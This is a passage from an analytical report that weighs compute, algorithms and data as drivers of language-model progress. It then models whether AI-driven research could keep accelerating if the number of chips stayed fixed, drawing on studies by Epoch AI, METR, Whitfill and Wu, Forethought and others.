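At least one of the inputs must be too high. It is probably not the threefold figure for efficiency, which covers only pre-training and is lower than most later estimates. The slope is more likely to be too high, because it already includes some of the effect of better algorithms, which the sum then counts twice. Compute may also have grown more slowly than fivefold. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observed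 in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute had only tripled each year, the original slope would give 14.3 points, close to the actual figure, and compute would account for half of the progress.

The result is very sensitive to the slope. The figures below assume that compute grows fivefold a year and the index rises by 14.5 points.

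| Points per log unit of compute | Points from compute | Points left over | Implied yearly growth in efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 times | 72% |
| 5.4 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 times | 60% |
| 4.5 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 5 times | 50% |
| 3.5 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 13 times | 39% |

Some evidence supports the bottom row. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe, so that better algorithms would not affect the slope. They had enough data for three families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168 per log unit on the paper's own scale. The frontier rose by about 0.69 units a year on that scale after April 2024, which corresponds to the 14 to 15 points a year on the ECI, so 0.168 is equivalent to about 3.5 ECI points. This is the cleanest available evidence that 6.5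 is too steep, but it comes from only twelve models, all from Meta, and the three families' slopes ranged from the equivalent of 2.5 points to 4.2.

### The best models and all the others

The largest study to favour compute is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each one's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam test MMLU. They then fitted this regression:

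log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent correct. The period effect measures improvements that all developers shared, and the developer effect measures how much better one company does than small developers with the same compute. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

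Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance, developer effects 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent. The regression left the other 47 per cent unexplained, partly because many models were recorded as having the same compute, so compute could not explain the differences between them. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models derive from just 211 base models, and the researchers assigned each one the amount of training text used for its base.

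Models from the same company also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. After allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for exam questions looks efficient on an exam. Even so, someone who knew only the developer and the amount of compute used would have predicted a particular model's score poorly.

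At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to compute, and 88 per cent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The study's headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from these estimates. It is a share of each model's level of performance, which depends on the chosen starting point. The change between the two models is easier to interpret. Llama 2 scored 30.2 per cent after a correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6.

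| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

On these figures, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 did worse than a typical OpenAI model with so much compute would have done. (The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

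Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so this is an average factor of roughly 3.5 a year, in line with other estimates. But in the regression, all of the gain came between the first and middle periods, with no further shared progress by the last.

Algorithms mattered much more for small models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a leading developer to score 15 per cent used 10²³·¹ FLOP. By the end of the data, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached the same score with a fiftieth of that compute. Shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to the reduction. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, so the count omits most of the compute used to produce it.

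### Checking the 5,000-fold rise

The frontier result depends heavily on a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute, from 10²³·⁹ FLOP for Llama 2 to 10²⁷·⁶ for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the GPT-4.5 figure. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai and describe those estimates as very uncertain.

The estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5 looks too high. It is 40 times the 10²⁶ that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have likely passed. Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 came out 19 months apart, and at fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute would have grown about 13-fold in that time. Starting from Llama 2 also exaggerates the increase, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, four months earlier.

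If GPT-4.5 actually used 10²⁶ FLOP, compute rose about 125-fold between the two models. With the regression's slope unchanged, that increase accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 units of log-odds, or about two-thirds. The unexplained shortfall of 1.3 also shrinks almost to zero. A model may seem far less efficient than its developer's other models because it is, or because its compute figure is too high.

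Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on the website, and compute remained the largest source of improvement at the frontier. The ranking therefore seems sound, but the figure of 80 to 90 per cent does not deserve much weight. The slope for large models is also uncertain. Among the 61 largest models from leading developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, against 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. The smaller gain could reflect diminishing returns or poor compute estimates, which flatten a fitted line.

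The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the researchers could not count the compute those models use while reasoning. They report that progress at the frontier appears less dependent on scale when the ten excluded models are included. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model, and OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on their index. So the 88 per cent describes the best non-reasoning model of early 2025, when reasoning models already led.

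### Innovations that pay off only at scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper behind the threefold figure, studied hundreds of past models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale compute provided about 62 per cent of the growth in effective compute and algorithms 38 per cent.

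*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for the inventions responsible for the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers used ablation, removing one component from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested changes to activation functions, normalisation, position encodings, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, all standard parts of a training recipe. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes tested, including the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave only a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Adding generous estimates from the literature for three further improvements raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

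The proposed explanation is that a few innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. A scale-invariant innovation that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. By contrast, suppose an old and a new design reach the same error with the same compute, but halving that error takes 1,000 times more compute with the old design and only 100 times more with the new one. The new design then needs a tenth of the compute to reach the lower error.

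| Error, relative to the start | Extra compute, old design | Extra compute, new design | Saving from the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1/4 | 1 million times | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 1/8 | 1 billion times | 1 million times | 1,000 times |

A developer who adopts the new design and then only buys more chips will appear to make algorithmic progress every year.

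The researchers identified two scale-dependent innovations. The first was replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with Transformers. In their experiments, Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated this gain to 352 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. The second was switching from the older recipe for balancing model size and text to the Chinchilla one, which gave a further gain of 3.7 times at that scale. Everything else contributed 2.6 times. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360 times, and the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

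This is an extrapolation from very small models. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while Llama 2 70B has over 2,000 times as many. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the budget at which the researchers calculated the gains. Over that range, a small error in either slope becomes a large error in the estimate. Using the results as they stood in early 2026, Epoch AI found that extending them to 10²³ FLOP gave a gain of over 20,000 times. When the researchers themselves tested errors of up to 25 per cent in the difference between the slopes, the two innovations still made up most of the gain. But specialists have spent years tuning large Transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the fitted line suggests.

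The study is also hard to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and a small one by current standards, so neither the switch to Transformers nor an increase in scale can explain the gain. Some of it may come from software that keeps chips busier, which reduces training time but not FLOP, and some from inventions made after 2023, the last year the other study covers.

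If the scale-dependent account is even partly right, compute improved models directly and also made existing algorithmic inventions more effective. Growth accounting attributes the second effect to algorithms.

### Higher estimates for algorithms

Using the slopes from the Llama families, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, of which about 0.30 would have happened without any growth in compute, so algorithms account for 54 per cent of the gain. The slopes are uncertain, and the estimate depends on which one is used. Efficiency grew fourfold a year with the Llama 2 slope and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 slope. The method also assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

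Anson Ho, the lead author of that paper and the 2024 one, has since raised his estimate of efficiency growth. In the essay for Epoch AI, his best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold rise in efficiency would account for 59 per cent of progress. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and his own earlier work assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this assumption is false, and that correcting for it could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

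One of Ho's comparisons avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU. Ho estimates from this that efficiency grew by a factor of two to five each year.

Several other estimates fall between three and four times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading. Of the three estimates it compares, which have halving times between six and eight months, two are about training and the third is about the cost of running a model. It argues that the third mostly reflects distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

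### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of the remainder came from data rather than from algorithms in the ordinary sense. He describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data. He thinks actual algorithmic progress has increased since then, through reinforcement learning, new attention designs from DeepSeek and a new optimiser called Muon. He notes, though, that reinforcement learning also depends on starting with better data.

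Epoch AI finds much of this persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient. Yet their designs are not very different. The larger change is in their training data. Developers used to train on lightly cleaned web pages, but now they filter text heavily and use models to write more text for particular skills. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Learning from another model's output can also save much compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute.

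Savings of this kind depend partly on the compute that somebody first used to train the larger model. Microsoft's Phi models, which Millidge uses as an example, learned largely from text written by other models. Mertens and colleagues estimate in their regression that Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient as small developers, second only to Nvidia, which is slightly higher. Some of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from the chips that trained other companies' models.

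Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a September 2026 experiment. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved performance as much as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better recipes improved it as much as using 3.7 times as much. They measured performance with ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

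The ratio may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from mediocre text and may need all the text it can get. Patel and Han also argue that compute savings understate what better recipes achieved. Many of the inventions let developers use far more compute by keeping large training runs from failing or making them fast enough to finish. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure a benefit that appears only on thousands of chips.

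### A study of professional tasks

Benchmarks may not reflect useful work, so Merali (2025) measured people's output instead in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report or analysing a test. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. People finished about 8 per cent faster for each year newer their model was.

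Merali attributes 56 per cent of this gain to compute and 44 per cent to algorithms. One regression, of working time on the model's release date, gives the total gain of 8.3 per cent a year. Another, of working time on training compute, finds that tenfold more compute goes with about 6 per cent less time. Compute in the sample grew about 6.1 times a year, so it contributed 4.8 per cent a year. Subtracting that from the total leaves 3.5 per cent for algorithms. (These numbers actually give a split of 58 to 42, which also appears in the paper's discussion.)

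The evidence for this split is weak. The result for compute has a p-value of about 0.31, so an effect at least this large would appear about three times in ten even if compute made no difference. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that compute contributed nothing, or that it contributed everything. The compute regression also doesn't control for release date, so its slope, like the ECI slope, includes some of the benefit of better algorithms. As a result, the subtraction understates the contribution of algorithms.

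When the models in the experiment did the analytical and writing tasks alone, each tenfold increase in compute raised the average grade by half a point out of seven, and the best models scored above six. People who used the same models scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, so the quality of assisted work showed no progress to attribute to either compute or algorithms.

### Why the shares have no single answer

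Even perfect data would not settle how much of past progress came from compute, because the answer depends on which gain is counted first. Suppose compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, so effective compute rises from 1 unit to 15. If compute is counted first, it adds 4 units and efficiency adds 10. If efficiency is counted first, it adds 2 units and compute adds 12. Compute's share of the 14-unit gain is 29 per cent in the first case and 86 per cent in the second.

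Taking logarithms removes the problem in this case, because it turns the multiplication into addition. Compute then gets 59 per cent of the credit in either order. But this split holds only for a measure of capability that rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as the ECI roughly does. It need not hold for the length of the tasks AI can complete or the money it earns.

Taking logarithms does not settle how to divide the credit if some innovations are scale-dependent. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme formula, in which capability equals the smaller of A (algorithmic efficiency) and T (compute), multiplied by T. Better algorithms are then useless until there is enough compute to exploit them. If A and T both rise from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Raising compute alone takes it to 1,000, and raising efficiency alone leaves it at 100. On a logarithmic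 scale, compute therefore gets half the credit if it is counted first, and all of it if algorithms are counted first.

Real improvements also overlap, so their combined gain can be smaller than the product of their separate gains. In Patel and Han's experiment, the separate gains multiply to 44 times, but the 2025 recipe on the 2025 data was about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe on the 2019 data. In the ablation study, the separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, but the changes together gave 7.9 times. Any percentages credited to data and model design have to divide up the smaller total.

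Using a regression, Mertens and colleagues estimate that if compute had stayed fixed, shared progress and better company methods would have lifted a model at Llama 2's level from 30 per cent on MMLU-Pro to about 54 per cent. This assumes that developers would have found the same methods without the extra compute they used to look for them.

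## Could research keep improving AI if the number of chips stood still?

Researchers test most new algorithms by training models with them, so research needs chips too. A fixed number of chips would slow research, unless people or AI systems could find good ideas with fewer or smaller tests.

### From an idea to a tested method

A new training method usually begins as a guess, for instance that a different rule for adjusting the weights will reach the same loss sooner. Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether the guess is right, so a researcher trains two small models that differ only in that rule and compares them. Chance affects every training run, so she repeats both several times. If the new rule still looks better, her team tries it on larger models, because some gains shrink or disappear as models grow. The last trials before the final training run can be very large.

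Suppose a team tests 100 ideas at a ten-thousandth of the compute of its planned final run, ten of them at a hundredth, and the best three at a tenth. Together, the small tests use 1 per cent as much compute as the final run, the medium ones 10 per cent, and the large ones 30 per cent. Most of the experimental compute goes to checking a few ideas at large scale, so how many chips the team needs depends mainly on how far it can trust small tests.

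Even small experiments can cost more than the reasoning that goes into them. In July 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on AI agents that tried to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A training run took less than two minutes, but experiments still accounted for about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had four servers of H100s constantly available. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but METR found no gains when it retested their programs.

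Testing an idea costs far more in some areas of research than in others. METR expects that researchers can test some improvements in post-training and inference cheaply, whereas a pre-training method for the largest models may need millions of dollars of compute to confirm that it works. If the number of chips stopped growing, pre-training research would probably be held back the most.

### How much compute goes to experiments

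Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024. The share for final runs would be about 12 per cent if the cost were spread over one year, and about 8 per cent if it were spread over three.

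Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model's final training run separately. It estimated that GPT-4.5, the largest, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Near the middle of those ranges, 65,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $375 million.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' released models.

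| | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether followers need fewer experiments.

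These are shares of spending, and they may understate the final runs' share of computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often while researchers fix errors or wait between runs. If a dollar spent on experiments bought half as much computation as a dollar spent on a final run, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of OpenAI's computation instead of 10.

A developer whose chip supply stopped growing could still enlarge its final runs for a while by doing fewer experiments. On the 2024 figures, OpenAI could have made its final runs four times as large by cutting everything else by a third. But the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so this would have replaced less than one year of growth, and it would have slowed OpenAI's research. OpenAI instead bought more compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development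 was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

### A production function for research

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates the amount of progress to the inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- A is algorithmic efficiency.
- K is experimental compute.
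- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- F is research effort, which combines K and L.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.
- λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

Research effort takes this form:

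F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a developer raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. A high σ means that either input can easily replace the other.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight in a laboratory's research effort, and set the current level of all three to 1. Labour then rises to 100, perhaps because the laboratory runs AI researchers, but compute for experiments stays at 1.

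If σ is 2, the formula becomes F = (0.5 × √K + 0.5 × √L)². Research effort rises to (0.5 + 5)², or about 30 times its old level. This could happen if the new researchers worked out from theory and old results most of what the laboratory used to learn from experiments.

If σ is 0.1, the exponents inside the brackets become −9, and research effort rises by only 8 per cent. This would fit a laboratory in which every idea needs its own training run of a fixed size, so the new researchers mostly wait for chips. Effort would also rise by only 8 per cent with 100 times the chips and the same staff, because the staff would not have enough ideas to test.

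| Labour, with compute fixed | Effort if σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.08 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 3.7 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.08 |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break. At 1 or above, it has none.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

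Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A developer that keeps its costs as low as possible will follow this rule, in which w is the wage and r is the price of compute:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

If compute becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages and developers respond by using about 20 per cent more of it per researcher, σ is about 2, and if they don't change the ratio, σ is zero. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute prices and compute use, and estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour substitutes for compute very easily.

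They then replaced the compute input, K, with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run, because useful experiments may have to grow as models grow. This number is proportional to the developer's experimental compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

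The two answers differ because they measure the price of compute differently. Developers spent a growing share of their money on compute. A unit of calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure they were switching to the input that had become cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive, so by that measure they were spending more on compute even as its price rose, which suggests that they could not do without it.

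The contradiction also appears when Whitfill and Wu use only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage data (the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01). But when they calculate compute prices differently, the higher estimate drops to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 would put a ceiling on what extra labour could achieve.

The data on experimental compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor everywhere, σ is unaffected because the constant in the equation absorbs the error, but a ratio that changed over time would affect σ. A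 fixed ratio also implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a developer could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their lower estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

The question remains open. The calculation-based version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely. We can't tell which version is right from four companies that all scaled up over the same decade.

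### AI researchers on fixed hardware

People who expect research to keep improving AI without new chips are usually thinking of research done by AI systems. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, a developer can run many copies of it. The copies find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more copies or smarter ones, and these find further improvements. Forethought calls the possible result a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates while the hardware stays the same.

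Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes under seven. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third takes about 19. The example assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, which they can't if they are waiting for experiments.

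Whitfill and Wu give the conditions for progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware, once AI can do everything a human researcher does.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

When σ is above 1, extra AI labour can substitute for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu consider acceleration plausible. When σ is below 1, research effort can grow only up to a limit. Progress can then accelerate only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff would keep speeding up, which they think is unlikely.

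Research would continue at the ceiling. If φ is zero, constant effort adds the same amount to efficiency each year. A laboratory that triples its efficiency in the first year would then go from 1 to 3, and on to 5, 7 and 9. Its efficiency would keep rising, but the yearly gain would fall from 200 per cent to 67, 40 and 29 per cent.

Critics of the fixed-hardware argument have taken values for σ from other industries. One study of American manufacturing puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with this value, even unlimited AI labour would make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as today (nearer five without Forethought's rounding). Estimates of σ from the wider economy give limits ranging from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

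Forethought thinks most of these limits are too low. Economists usually observe small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousandfold. Their studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI systems doing research might do that within weeks. They could design better experiments, run more of them at small scale and stop failing ones early. These are reasons to distrust the factory figure, but they don't give us a better estimate.

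Forethought also argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that the compute these need doesn't fall as the largest models grow. Forethought replies that the number of experiments the world could run near that size has fallen for a decade without slowing algorithmic progress.

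Recent growth rates support the claim that the number of possible full-size training runs is falling. The size of training runs has grown fivefold a year and the chip stock 3.3-fold, so the number of full-size runs the world's chips could perform falls by about a third each year, or to roughly a fifth in four years. But over the same period developers had more compute for experiments of every other size, and they hired many more researchers. This suggests that they can manage with fewer full-size tests, but it doesn't show that they could manage with no growth in experimental compute.

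METR's NanoGPT trial gives some idea of how well AI agents could do AI research by mid-2026. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to make training 1 per cent faster. At first, the best agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found real improvements for less money than that, but people were better value once spending passed a few thousand dollars. The agents worked alone, so the trial doesn't show how much they could speed up human researchers.

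### Research aimed at smaller scales

The ablation experiments described earlier suggest that the largest algorithmic gains of the past depended on growing compute. If so, a fixed chip stock would cut off much of that source of progress. In an appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute and looked for methods that would use it. Without that expectation, they might look for ways to get more from training runs of a fixed size, as university laboratories with few chips already do.

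According to the same ablation study, efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models. If small-scale research could do no better than that, moving all research to small models would slow progress a lot. But the 1.5 figure comes from years when the best-funded researchers were working on large models, so it may understate what they could achieve if they had to work on small ones.

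NanoGPT is more encouraging. Its contributors work towards a small, fixed target, and METR reports that successive contributions have kept producing similar percentage gains. One of their inventions, the Muon optimiser, is now widely used elsewhere, so at least some methods found at small scale are useful beyond it. Nobody has shown that such methods could replace most of the gains from larger runs.

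### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help research before progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed one:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per log unit of efficiency) > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, so the return is 1, and 1 per cent more effort eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency. For the last term, they use the slope of 6.5 from the regression of the ECI on training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way. One per cent more efficiency then adds 0.065 points to the ECI.

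To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by another 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point (1 divided by 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

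This 9 per cent is the number in the calculation with the least evidence behind it. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on how capability affects research effort, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

Research also speeds up less than the people doing it, because experiments take as long as before. Suppose labour makes up a third of research effort and σ is 1. A fourfold gain in labour productivity then raises effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3 per cent per point. If σ is below 1, the benefit is smaller still, because experiments become the bottleneck.

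But averaging over 16 points could hide a recent acceleration. If productivity had doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, each of those five would have raised productivity by 15 per cent, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising.

The threshold is also uncertain, but the ECI slope affects it less than one might expect. The formula reduces to the yearly growth of research effort (about 1.1 in natural logarithms) divided by the number of ECI points that better algorithms add in a year. The earlier estimates of that number ranged from about 4 to 9, depending on the slope, which puts the threshold between 27 and 12 per cent, still above 9 per cent. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and the slope stayed at 6.5, the threshold would be only 7 per cent, but algorithms would then account for the whole yearly rise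 in the index, with no contribution from compute.

The growth of research effort is harder to estimate because developers don't publish what they spend running AI for their own research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

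### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

AI can become more useful to research by doing new tasks or by doing familiar ones with less computing power. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli finds that AI progress can accelerate on fixed hardware only if both improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people hold up research. If it only learns new tasks, the developer has to spread the same chips over more of them, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

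Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which must exceed one. For efficiency, he divides the logarithm of growth in the output of a given amount of inference compute (about 2.5-fold a year) by the logarithm of growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and estimates of how research work divides into short and long tasks, and gets 3.45. Capability seems to be improving fast enough, but the return for efficiency is very close to one.

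The inputs are too uncertain to say whether efficiency is above or below the threshold. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of them. He says this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. The rate of efficiency growth alone accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

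The model leaves out experimental compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so it cannot be used to test whether a fixed number of chips would hold research back. Just counting experimental compute as part of past research effort changes the result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort, including both people and experiments, grew threefold a year. At that rate, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.84, and progress on fixed hardware would slow.

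### Measuring σ directly

Cunningham and colleagues propose that developers give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the teams' progress. This would avoid the main problem with Whitfill and Wu's data, in which wages, prices and model sizes all changed together, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

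A survey that asked managers about doubling their researchers could detect a σ close to zero. If they said that doubling researchers would bring 8 per cent more progress, and that doubling the chips for experiments as well would bring 100 per cent more, experiments would clearly be the bottleneck. The survey could hardly distinguish between higher values of σ, because doubling labour raises research effort by 38 per cent when σ is 0.7 and by 46 per cent when it is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. The difference is much larger with 100 times the labour, which multiplies effort by 3.7 when σ is 0.7 and by 30 when it is 2. No laboratory can hire 100 times as many people for a test, but it could give some teams 100 times as many AI agents with the same chips for experiments. The result would apply only to the agents used, because better ones might need fewer experiments to reach the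 same conclusion.

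## Cases in which chips and capability did not move together

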